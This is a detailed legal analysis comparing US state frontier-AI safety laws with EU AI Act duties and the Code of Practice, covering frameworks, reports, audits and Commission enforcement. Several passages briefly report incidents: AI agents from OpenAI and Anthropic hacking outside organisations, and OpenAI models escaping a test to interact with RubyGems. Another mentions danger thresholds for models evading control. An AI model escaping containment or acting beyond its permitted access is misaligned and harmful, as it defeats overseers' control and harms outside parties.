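Developers publish the main US documents, so SB 53 lets them remove trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The main European documents go to the AI Office. The Code requires signatories to submit their frameworks unredacted, and their model reports with only the redactions that national security laws require. Signatories must publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

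Redactions are one of the easier differences to resolve. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a document to keep the unredacted information for five years, so the developer will still have the missing passages. It could send them to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential under Article 78 of the Act. The Code also allows a developer to submit its Model Report as a public link, provided the public version is complete.

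In California, a developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework. Under the Code, it must give the AI Office the updated framework within five working days of approving it. A company that prepared one update for both would have to meet the shorter deadline.

The confidential American filings are harder to use, because no state law requires anyone to send a copy to the European Commission. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version, an earlier text of SB 315, lists only American bodies as permitted recipients of incident reports from state agencies. New York's office may, at its discretion, pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". That wording might be wide enough to include a foreign regulator, though the law doesn't mention one. The simplest solution is for the developer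 to send the Commission a copy itself.

The Illinois audits will add a check that neither the US nor the EU has now. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor can see unredacted documents, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations.

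However, the auditor checks compliance with the Illinois law, including its catastrophic-risk framework, and does not have to test the model. An auditor could find that a developer had carried out every test it promised, even if none of those tests covered manipulation. The audit therefore could not replace the Code's independent evaluations.

### A framework written for both

A developer could avoid many of these differences by writing one framework for both the US and the EU. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, shows what that might look like in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer. METR compared a version from August 2025 with one from November, after California had passed SB 53.

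The November version matches provisions of the Code and the AI Act with those of SB 53. METR marks which passages derive from the Code or the AI Act, which derive from SB 53, and which are examples or good practice that neither directly requires. The framework comes mostly from the Code and covers all four of the Code's named risks, as well as model evaluations, security, incident response and outside testing.

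Judging by the section headings, SB 53 required few additions. The clearest is a section on reports about the risks of internal use, which the August version lacked. METR also uses the Code to meet SB 53's requirement that a framework describe how the developer incorporates international standards and industry best practices. It cites that clause beside its statement that the framework aims to meet or exceed the Code.

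This suggests that adapting a European framework for California is much easier than the reverse, though it is only one example. METR warns that the draft may not fully comply with either set of rules, and does not think it would reduce risks to acceptable levels. The draft also has placeholders where a real company would have to make difficult decisions. It shows how a common framework could be organised, but not that any company has complied with one.

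For a company that has to write the document, METR's passage-by-passage marking is more useful than the broader CSIS comparison, which identifies the elements that nine frameworks share.

A single framework also creates a legal risk in the US. New York's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. If a company put its European promises about security or outside testing into the same document, those promises might become enforceable in New York. A cautious lawyer might prefer a core framework for both the US and the EU, with a separate European supplement, even if that meant more paperwork.

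### A worked example

Suppose a US company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it in California and the EU on the same day. Its framework and transparency report contain only what SB 53 requires. The framework sets danger thresholds for biological weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and evading control. In the report, the company summarises the tests, concludes that the model is below all three thresholds, and says that an outside laboratory helped with the biology tests.

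The table compares these documents with the eight main items in Articles 53 and 55.

| EU duty | US documents | What an EU supplement would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, 53(1)(a) | Partly satisfy | Architecture, training process, data, computing power and energy use |
| Information for downstream companies, 53(1)(b) | Partly satisfy | Input formats, integration instructions, capabilities and limits |
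| Copyright policy, 53(1)(c) | Miss | A policy for complying with EU copyright law |
| Training-content summary, 53(1)(d) | Miss | A completed and published AI Office template |
| Model evaluation, 55(1)(a) | Partly satisfy | Full results, methods and samples, and new tests for manipulation |
| Risk assessment and mitigation, 55(1)(b) | Partly satisfy | The missing risks, and a justification for the release |
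| Serious incidents, 55(1)(c) | Partly satisfy | A procedure for the EU's wider definition and the Code's deadlines |
| Cybersecurity, 55(1)(d) | Partly satisfy | The attackers it plans for, its full security measures and its physical protection |

The US documents partly satisfy six of the eight items and miss the other two. Some of the six are much closer to complete than others. For the biology tests, the company might only need to add the full results and some sample answers, because it has already run the tests. But the report gives downstream companies little more than a list of intended uses.

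The company's cyber test result is sound but insufficient for the EU AI Act. The tests found that the model could not carry out an attack by itself. The company did not test how much the model would help a human attacker, because SB 53 does not cover that risk. It would have to run new tests to fill this gap, not just rewrite the report. If the results were bad, it might have to add safeguards or delay the European release.

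If the company used METR's draft as its framework, it would do better on Article 55. For example, the Code requires risk tiers to be measurable, and the August version of the draft meets this for cyber by setting a threshold at a model that can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The framework would also commit the company to assessing manipulation and reporting incidents on time. The company would still have to run the tests and report the results in a Model Report.

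METR's framework is about safety and security and has no section on copyright or training content, so the marks for those two subjects would not change.

### Which gaps are easiest to close

Some gaps are only in form, and the company can close them with staff time and information it already has. It can restore redacted passages, attach full test results, move facts into the Model Documentation Form and send everything to the AI Office on time.

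Gaps of content require new work. In the example, the company would have to test for manipulation and for help to human attackers, argue that the remaining risks are acceptable, and add any security measures it lacks. The amount of new work depends more on the company than on the law. A developer that already tests for manipulation voluntarily only needs to report the results, which is a gap of form, while one that has done only the minimum California requires must also run the tests.

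A document written only for a US state law would not close the remaining gaps, because those duties refer to EU law or EU institutions. The clearest examples are the copyright policy and the training-content summary on the AI Office's template. Others are the authorised representative under Article 54 and the Code's incident category for infringements of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If the states added manipulation to their list of risks or shortened their deadlines, future US reports would cover more of Article 55, but the states have little reason to make companies explain how they comply with European copyright law.

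## Proving compliance case by case with US documents

The Act already lets any provider try this route. Article 53(4) allows "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the duties of every provider, and Article 55(2) does the same for the extra duties on models with systemic risk. A company that does not adhere to the Code may build its case partly from what it published in California.

### What the provider has to show

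The Act doesn't define "adequate" or set a form or deadline for the demonstration. It also doesn't require approval before release, so a provider can release its model in Europe while the Commission is still reviewing the demonstration, though the Commission may later find that the provider's measures fell short.

At this stage, the provider has to show that it complies. Suppose the company from the worked example above, whose framework was written only for California, tells the Commission that its model weights are secure. If the Commission finds the explanation unconvincing, it can ask for more information without showing that a thief could steal the weights. To impose a fine, however, the Commission must find under Article 101 that the provider broke the Act intentionally or negligently. The provider must also first have a chance to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

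A company can breach the Act before anyone considers whether its US documents are adequate. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that the model will meet it. Nothing the provider files in California satisfies this requirement.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give the fullest account of what the Commission expects after that. They set out its reading of the Act and do not bind the courts. One passage still describes the repealed power to approve codes by implementing act, but the advice for companies outside the Code does not depend on that power.

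The European Commission (2025) says such companies should report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures ensure compliance. It suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It warns that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models, at any point in a model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

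This makes the Code the standard even for companies that refused to sign it, which is debatable because the duty is in Article 55 and the Code is only one way of meeting it. A company might give outside testers 12 working days instead of the 20 that the Code suggests, and argue that this satisfies Article 55, which mentions no number. It must be possible to win that argument, or the word "alternative" would mean very little. But the company has to make a separate argument for each departure from the Code.

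The Commission offers the gap analysis only as an example, so a company could skip it and argue directly from the text of the Act. That seems unwise, because the officials reading the file know the Code well and will probably make the comparison themselves, without the company's explanation of each difference.

### A Californian framework as an exhibit

In a gap analysis, the company would use its Californian documents as evidence. It would go through the Code measure by measure, cite the relevant page of its framework or transparency report for each, and explain any difference. Four entries from the example company's analysis might look like this.

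| Measure in the Code | Exhibit | What the company argues or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable risk tiers | Framework: danger thresholds for biological weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and evading control | The thresholds do the same job for those risks; it attaches the scores that trigger each one |
| Enough time for outside testers | Transparency report: an outside laboratory helped with the biology tests | The laboratory had 12 days, but it already knew the previous model and reused its test set |
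| An updated framework to the AI Office within five working days | Framework: the company publishes changes within 30 days | It promises to send the AI Office each update within five working days |
| Assessment of harmful manipulation | None | It runs new tests and submits the results |

The exhibit supplies most of the proof in the first row and none in the last. This route exists for disputes like the one in the second row, where the company did something different and has a reason. The Commission might accept that reason for a model that closely resembles its predecessor and reject it for one that is far more capable.

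A framework filed under SB 53 is better evidence than an ordinary company policy because California requires large developers to follow theirs. The state also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they do, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. EU officials therefore have some reason to believe that a company does what its framework describes, but much less reason to assume that those measures are enough to comply with the AI Act.

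Who did the testing may also matter. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In the 2025 guidelines, the Commission promised to take into account that outside evaluation is a young field with inconsistent methods. The Commission may therefore be lenient with an American laboratory's report, but the company can expect questions about who paid the laboratory and what access it had.

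A company that submits its framework in answer to a formal request can be fined if the information is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If it submitted the redacted public version as a full description of its security, that description might be incomplete under the EU AI Act even if the same document counted as truthful under California law.

### What the Commission can ask for and test

Article 91 lets the Commission look beyond what a provider chooses to send. It may request the documentation the provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, or any additional information it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and indicate the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI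 Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. Lawyers may answer for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

The confidential American filings don't reach Brussels, but the Commission's power to request "any additional information" partly solves this problem. If the Commission needed an internal-use summary to assess compliance with the Act, it could ask the developer for a copy without any agreement with Cal OES.

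Whether it could do so for a model still in testing is less clear. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says that the duties on advanced models run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release, because the Act works like a product law and depends on ideas such as placing a product on the market. A company whose internal-use summary concerned an unreleased model would have an argument for withholding the summary, but a weaker one if the model was an early version of one it planned to sell in Europe.

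Article 92 allows the Commission to test the model itself. It may do this if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It can request access through an API (the interface software uses to reach the model) or other technical means, including source code. Under the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, independent experts should also be able to carry out evaluations for the AI Office.

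In the example, the Commission could accept the company's cyber result and still have experts test how much the model would help a human attacker. If they found that it would help a great deal, the company could have to add safeguards even though its framework was accurate, because the framework was evidence only about a narrower risk.

### How a case can end

Most cases will probably end without a formal decision. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers when those dialogues are not enough. A company might send its gap analysis, answer two rounds of questions, agree to test for manipulation, and hear nothing further. That is a good result for the company, but it leaves the company without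 a decision to show anyone.

If talks with a provider fail, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also request mitigation if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned recalls for "extreme cases" at a press briefing on 11 September 2026 (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

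Article 93(3) provides the closest equivalent to a formal settlement. If, during a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. A US developer could offer the relevant promises from its Californian framework, perhaps with additions, and the Commission could make them binding in the EU.

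That would be a kind of recognition, but it would leave the company little freedom. The European commitments would stay the same even if the company later weakened its framework in California. They would settle only the systemic risk they addressed, so a missing copyright policy would remain a breach. Article 93(3) also doesn't specify when the Commission may reopen the matter. EU competition law, which has a very similar procedure, allows reopening if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission would probably claim at least as much power to reopen cases under the AI Act.

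The last possibility is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For the company with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $60 million. For the start-up with $100 million, 3% is only $3 million, so the maximum would be €15 million, well over a tenth of its annual revenue. Refusing an information request can itself lead to a fine, regardless of the company's actual safety work (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

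When setting a fine, the Commission takes into account commitments made under Article 93(3) or a code of practice. A company that hasn't signed the Code can therefore still earn some credit by offering commitments late in the process. A promise made only to California falls into neither category, although the company could cite it as evidence that it had not been careless.

### The first information requests

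The Commission announced on 1 September 2026 that it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, according to the AFP report in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent the requests on 24 August. That date is consistent with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a reporter that the Commission had first used its powers that week.

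Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor AI can steal a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of models after release. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data.

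Reports differ on how many companies had to answer the safety questions. A spokesman told Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned safety, security and training. Virkkunen's account suggests that fewer companies were asked about safety. Mätzler's report that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 probably explains the difference.

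A company with a Californian framework could have attached some material on protecting unreleased weights and using outside assessors, but less on monitoring ordinary use after release and nothing on copyright. Companies without a European file would have had to write much of their answers from scratch under a deadline.

Mätzler says the requests show that the AI Office expects companies to have prepared by either signing the Code or complying with its three chapters in another way. This is one practitioner's reading, but it fits the 2025 guidelines and suggests that the AI Office treats the Code's contents as the starting point for all companies.

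The requests were fairly mild in form. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and Euractiv reported that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and can fine the company if it ignores that one too. EU competition law has a similar two-step system, in which a company may decline to answer a simple request but must answer one made by formal decision. The AI Office seems to have borrowed this system. If so, a company that needs time to adapt its American documents has a little more leeway than the size of the fines suggests.

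Documents that companies send voluntarily can help them avoid a request from the Commission, but they are not always enough. Virkkunen said that some providers got no request in August because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Bertuzzi's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) said that both companies had already handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

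This is the closest thing so far to a test of the route, but it is a weak one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, so they were not relying on alternative means, and it isn't known whether the documents included anything written for California. It does show that the AI Office will look beyond a company's existing documents when it investigates a particular incident. The AI Office asked, among other things, about the environments in which models run, which a general framework may cover in only a paragraph or two.

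An earlier incident shows a different limit. In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the AI Act required. A confidential filing in California would not have met this duty, because alternative means change only how a company shows that it complied.

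### Meta and xAI

Two large US developers need to prove compliance case by case for at least some of their duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to the website GPAI Safeguards. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, a company that opts out of a chapter can't use the Code to demonstrate compliance on the subjects that chapter covers.

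| | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation (Article 53) | Alternative means | Alternative means |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | Alternative means | Alternative means |
| Systemic-risk duties (Article 55) | Alternative means | The Code |
| Where a Californian framework would help | Mostly Article 55 | Hardly at all |

xAI's position is awkward for anyone who hopes that US reports will fill the gap. The subjects on which it must prove compliance by other means are documentation and copyright, where American safety reports have least to offer. Its framework would be useful for Article 55, but there it can already rely on the Code.

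Meta would have more use for a framework as evidence, since it has to make its own case on every duty. However, it may not have had to file one, because CSIS's count of models above the American threshold included none from Meta, though that count was probably too low. Meta can still submit the voluntary framework it first published in February 2025, since a document can serve as evidence even if no law required it. The voluntary framework would lack the extra weight that comes from California's power to penalise a developer for breaking its own promises.

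Meta's objection to the Code also makes it the natural company to test what "adequate" means. If Meta believes the Code requires more than the Act, it could submit measures that meet the Act's text and explain why the law doesn't require the rest. The Commission would then have to say, perhaps eventually in court, which parts of the Code only describe what Article 55 requires and which go further, and every US developer would benefit from the answer.

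No such answer is public. Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it in August, and the Commission has not named the recipients. The Commission also does not appear to have published any decision accepting or rejecting a company's alternative means of compliance. That may be because everything has gone smoothly, or because the examination has barely begun.

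### What an acceptance is worth

This route has considerable advantages over those that depend on governments. It needs no new law or help from the US government, and a company can use it for one duty at a time, even if its US documents are voluntary.

But an acceptance would cover only one provider and one set of facts. If the Commission accepted the example company's biology tests for a model released in March, it could still ask for better tests for a stronger model in September. Without a presumption of conformity, the company would have to make its case again. This matters more for AI than for most products because a developer may release several models a year.

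The Commission could also examine the same model again. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint channel for companies that build on a model and a whistleblower tool for people who work with its provider. An employee might report that the company had stopped following the framework it submitted. The scientific panel could also warn of a new danger. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. A framework that seemed adequate before the summer's incidents might no longer seem adequate.

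If the Commission accepted one company's US documents, other companies would get only limited help from that decision. EU law requires the Commission to treat comparable cases alike unless it has a good reason not to, so a second developer with nearly the same framework could ask for the same result. But it would struggle to prove that the cases were comparable, because the Commission must keep the first company's file confidential. Law firms and representatives that work for several providers might learn what the AI Office accepts long before the public does.

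Checking these documents is also slow for the regulator. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people in July 2026. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small team can check a file arranged in the Code's order much faster than a Californian framework with no comparison to the Code attached. Individual proof could work for a few large developers, but it would scale badly if dozens of companies each wanted their own documents recognised as adequate.

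### Could steady acceptance bind the Commission?

If the Commission accepted Californian frameworks as evidence of compliance for three years without complaint and then refused one, the developer might invoke the protection of legitimate expectations. This principle of EU law can hold an authority to an assurance that someone reasonably relied on.

The EU's Court of Justice requires precise assurances, as it explained in *Kahla Thüringen Porzellan* (2010), a state aid case. Three years of silence after each filing would not meet that standard. A letter stating that a particular method of protecting weights was adequate for a particular model would be much better. The company might use it to resist a fine for the period before the Commission changed its mind, but the letter would not be enough for the next model to pass its assessment.

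An assurance also cannot override the law. In *Thyssen v Commission* (1983), a steel company relied on what it said was an official's promise, and the Court held that no official can validly promise not to apply Community law. So even a signed letter from the AI Office could not excuse a US developer from having a copyright policy. The letter might still reduce the fine or make it hard for the Commission to show negligence.

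Companies can rely somewhat more on the 2025 guidelines. The Court held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) that when the Commission publishes rules on how it will use its discretion, it cannot depart from them in an individual case without reasons that are compatible with equal treatment. A company that submitted a careful gap analysis could reasonably object if the Commission refused to read it. But the Commission promised nothing about American documents, and it reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines. A court would probably treat the guidelines as a commitment to follow a procedure, not to reach a particular outcome.

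### When discretion becomes a waiver

The Commission has a good deal of freedom in how it enforces Chapter V. Articles 91 to 93 set out what it "may" do, and it can choose which problems to take up first. Before enforcement began, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that it was likely to start with widespread issues such as safety and security. EU courts have long accepted such choices. In *Automec* (1992), a competition case, the Court of First Instance held that the Commission may give complaints different priorities.

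It could use this freedom to reduce the work for companies with American reports. It might read a company's Californian transparency report before drafting questions, and leave out those that the report already answers. It might also give lower priority to a company with a detailed, audited framework. Both seem lawful as long as it bases these decisions on what the documents contain. A French developer such as Mistral should get the same treatment for an equally informative voluntary report.

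Another accommodation in the guidelines goes further but still seems acceptable. For models released before August 2025, the Commission does not require providers to retrain a model, or make it unlearn material, where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify this in their copyright policy and training summary. This makes compliance easier in a difficult case, but providers still have to produce both documents.

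The Commission could not, however, lawfully issue a notice exempting companies that comply with SB 53 from having a copyright policy. Parliament and the Council put that duty in Article 53, and the Commission has no power to remove it for a whole class of companies. An unwritten policy with the same effect would also exceed its powers, though it would be harder to detect. If the AI Office asked every European provider for its copyright policy but never asked an American provider that had filed in California, the pattern would be hard to explain as a matter of priorities.

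Challenging such a waiver could be difficult. Private companies often struggle to persuade the EU courts to review a decision not to act against someone else, so a competitor or a copyright holder might lose before a judge considered the substance. Member states and the European Parliament can bring a case more easily. Relying on the waiver would be risky for a US developer even without a lawsuit, because Article 53 would still apply and a later Commission could ask for the missing policy.

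## Codes of practice as a channel for foreign reports

A company that has signed the Code of Practice can skip much of this individual argument, because the Commission has already assessed the Code. If the company also has US documents, its main task is to fit them into the reports the Code requires. The Code's current text allows much of this, and a revision could allow a little more.

### How a code comes about

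Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and helps others to draw up codes of practice. According to the amended text on the web page *Article 56*, the office may invite all model providers and the member states' AI authorities to help draft them. Civil society groups, academics, independent experts and companies that build on the models may support the process. The office must aim to ensure that a code sets out clear objectives and commitments, and that participants report regularly on how they carry out those commitments. Reporting commitments must reflect each participant's size.

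The Act does not specify who writes a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the 2025 Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They published three drafts before the final version, which came more than two months after the Act's deadline. Most of the experts worked at institutions outside the EU, mainly in the US, the UK and Canada, so foreign expertise shaped the Code before any US state had a frontier AI law.

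A code then needs a favourable assessment. In the 2026 amendment, the European Union gave the job of assessing codes to the Commission, which must decide whether the code covers Articles 53 and 55 and publish its finding. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board cannot veto a code, but the Commission would need good reasons to go against the Board's opinion.

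The 2025 Code passed its assessment under the earlier wording. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission found that the Code "adequately covers" the two articles. It noted that the Code had no formal performance indicators, but considered the reporting commitments adequate for current implementation. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission linked the Code's commitments to specific duties, such as the documentation in Annex XI and the incident reports in Article 55. The Commission would probably compare a revised Code with each duty in the same way.

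### What a signatory gains

Providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. According to recital 41 of the 2026 amendment, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity.

If a signatory follows every security measure in the Code and thieves still copy its model, the company can offer its adherence as evidence of compliance, but the Commission can weigh that evidence against everything else it knows. Samwald and colleagues, who drafted the Code, acknowledge in its first objective that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

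The amendment deleted the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity, but Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code. Recital 41 also clears this up by explaining that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". The recital cites Article 54(2), which concerns authorised representatives, but lawmakers almost certainly meant Article 55(2), the reliance clause for models with systemic risk. A court would probably disregard this error.

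Signing the Code has larger practical benefits than its legal effect suggests. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep to the Code. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many of the companies likely to have US frontier disclosures can therefore already use this route.

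### Whether a state law is an "approach" or a "standard"

Article 56(1) requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it helps others draw up a code of practice. Recital 116 extends this to reviewing and adapting a code. Neither defines the phrase.

A Californian law isn't obviously one of the "international approaches" mentioned in Article 56(1). The phrase more naturally describes something that several countries share, such as the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Recital 110 uses it to introduce a list of dangers, including chemical and biological weapons and problems of human control. Samwald and colleagues cite both Article 56(1) and recital 110 for their choice of the four risks that every signatory must assess. They used international approaches to decide what the Code should cover, which is different from accepting reports written for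 another government.

Still, three US states now have nearly the same law. Its central idea is that a company publishes a safety framework, follows it and reports on the results. This resembles the commitments that developers from several countries made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, so it seems reasonable to call it an international approach, even if some of its latest versions come from state legislatures.

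An individual company would gain little from winning this argument. The AI Office only has to take such approaches into account, so it could study SB 53 and adopt none of it. The duty also concerns how a code is written, and gives a provider no right to have its own documents accepted. Moreover, a report filed under SB 53 is one company's account of its own models, not an approach that the AI Office would have to consider.

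"Standard" has a narrower meaning. The EU's general law on standardisation, Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, defines a standard as a voluntary technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated use. SB 53 does not meet this definition, because a legislature adopted it and companies must obey it.

The AI Act borrows that definition only for harmonised standards, so one could argue that "standards" has a looser meaning in Article 56(8), under which the AI Office encourages the review of codes "in light of emerging standards". But the same paragraph requires the AI Office to help assess "available standards", a phrase that fits technical documents much better than statutes.

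The most direct opening for foreign reports is a recital in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, under which signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that those standards cover the chapter's provisions. The wording is cautious, and the recital is not one of the Code's commitments. Under the standardisation law, international standards come from three global bodies: ISO, the IEC and the ITU.

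The drafters also seem to have distinguished standards from other guidance. Signatories must describe how far their security measures align with international standards "or other relevant guidance", and the example given is a report by RAND, an American research institute, on securing model weights. A US document can therefore inform compliance with the Code without being a standard. However, RAND's report gives advice on how to protect a model, while a company's filing only describes what that company does.

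A US framework can still be useful evidence that a company follows a standard. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. If a company's framework showed in detail that it protected its model weights in line with an ISO standard, the company could rely on the standard and submit the framework as evidence.

Another recital encourages new methods. If a provider can show that a more efficient method achieves equal or better safety, the drafters want others to recognise it and consider adopting it. An American developer might use this to defend an unusual way of testing for biological risks, but it would not help a developer that had only found a less expensive way to do its paperwork.

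### Filing US documents under the current Code

A signatory can attach a US document to a European report without settling these questions. The Code specifies what each report must contain and when the AI Office must receive it, but doesn't require the signatory to have written the material for the EU.

| Document under the Code | US document that fits | Use without changing the Code | What the signatory must add |
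|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Frontier AI framework | As the main text, unredacted | Missing risks, triggers for extra tests, forecasts and named responsibilities |
| Model Report | Transparency report or system card | As an annex or by reference | Reasons for release, full results, samples and planned development |
| Incident report | Report to a state agency | As an annex | The Code's other items, and later updates |
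| Published summaries | Public framework and transparency report | As most of the summary | Short accounts of the parts written only for the EU |

The framework is the easiest document to share between the two systems. A developer could publish it in California and give the AI Office the unredacted version, provided it contained everything in the Code's Measure 1.1. For each risk with defined danger levels, that measure requires the developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its existing models have reached, and to explain the assumptions behind the estimate. SB 53 does not require such forecasts, so a developer that has written its framework only for California would have to add them.

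SB 53 and the Code both require a company to review its framework every year, and one review could serve both. Under the Code, the review must record any failure to follow the framework since the last review, with the reasons, and the company must plan remedies if the failure might happen again. A company that reviewed its framework only for SB 53 might check that the text was still current without recording any of this.

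To avoid duplication in the Model Report, the Code says signatories may refer to information that they have "already provided" to the AI Office in other reports or notifications. A filing that only Cal OES has received does not qualify, because the AI Office must already have the document. A company could fix this by sending the AI Office its transparency report and then citing particular pages of it in the Model Report.

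The drafters may have been thinking mainly of filings under the Act, such as the notice that a model has reached the systemic-risk threshold, but their wording is broader. A company that is unsure can attach the document instead.

Elsewhere, the Code already expects signatories to reuse existing documents. A signatory may link to its published description of how it wants the model to behave, and to reports by outside evaluators. If an American laboratory tested the model for the company's Californian report, the company can submit the laboratory's own report, but it must respect any confidentiality agreement and explain why it chose that laboratory.

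The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including for building or checking other models. A developer could also annex the relevant part of the confidential summary on internal use that it sent to California, as long as that part concerned the same model.

A US report would not work as a temporary substitute for the Model Report. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the signatory considers the risks acceptable. SB 53 doesn't require this explanation, so the signatory would have to write the most difficult part of the European report first.

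A state filing on a serious incident can only supplement the European report. The first report under the Code includes a description of available material on the model's involvement, and the signatory could list its state filing there and attach it. The signatory may redact the report only as far as other EU law requires, so it could not omit a passage merely because Californian law treats the filing as confidential.

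US reports match the published summaries most closely. Signatories may remove sensitive details from these summaries, and the summary of a Model Report needs only high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and safeguards. A Californian framework and transparency report together will often contain more than that. They would still omit anything the company had assessed only for the EU, such as manipulation, so the company would need to add a page or two.

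Signatories must arrange internal and, where appropriate, external assurance that their risk management is adequate, and the Code names third-party auditors as one possible source. From 2028, the Illinois audits could also provide part of this assurance. However, the Code's definition of independence requires that the auditor have no financial dependence on the company, so a small firm that earned most of its income from one developer might not qualify.

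Some companies have started to match their existing work to the Code. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with it (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). A public outline is useful preparation, but a signatory must still give the AI Office the full documents.

All of this concerns the Safety and Security chapter, since US safety reports have little to offer on the subjects of the other two.

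### What a revised Code could accept

A revision could turn these informal possibilities into a rule. For example, the Code might let a signatory use a document prepared under a foreign law to provide any item in a Model Report, as long as the document was up to date, covered the item fully and had no redactions. An annex could then list the items for which US reports are usually suitable, such as intended uses, danger thresholds for biological weapons and the role of outside testers.

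The AI Office would organise the work under Article 56(8) and could appoint independent experts again. Signatories would want to comment, as would European developers with no US report to file. Article 56(3) does not mention foreign regulators, but Cal OES officials could probably contribute as "other relevant stakeholders", which might help the drafters find out what California's forms contain.

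The Commission would then have to assess the new text, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion. The amended Article 56 has no separate procedure for revisions, but the 2025 finding concerned the 2025 text, and it would be strange if a code could keep that approval after its drafters had changed what companies must report. After an adverse finding, signatories might no longer be able to rely on any of the revised Code, not just the new clause.

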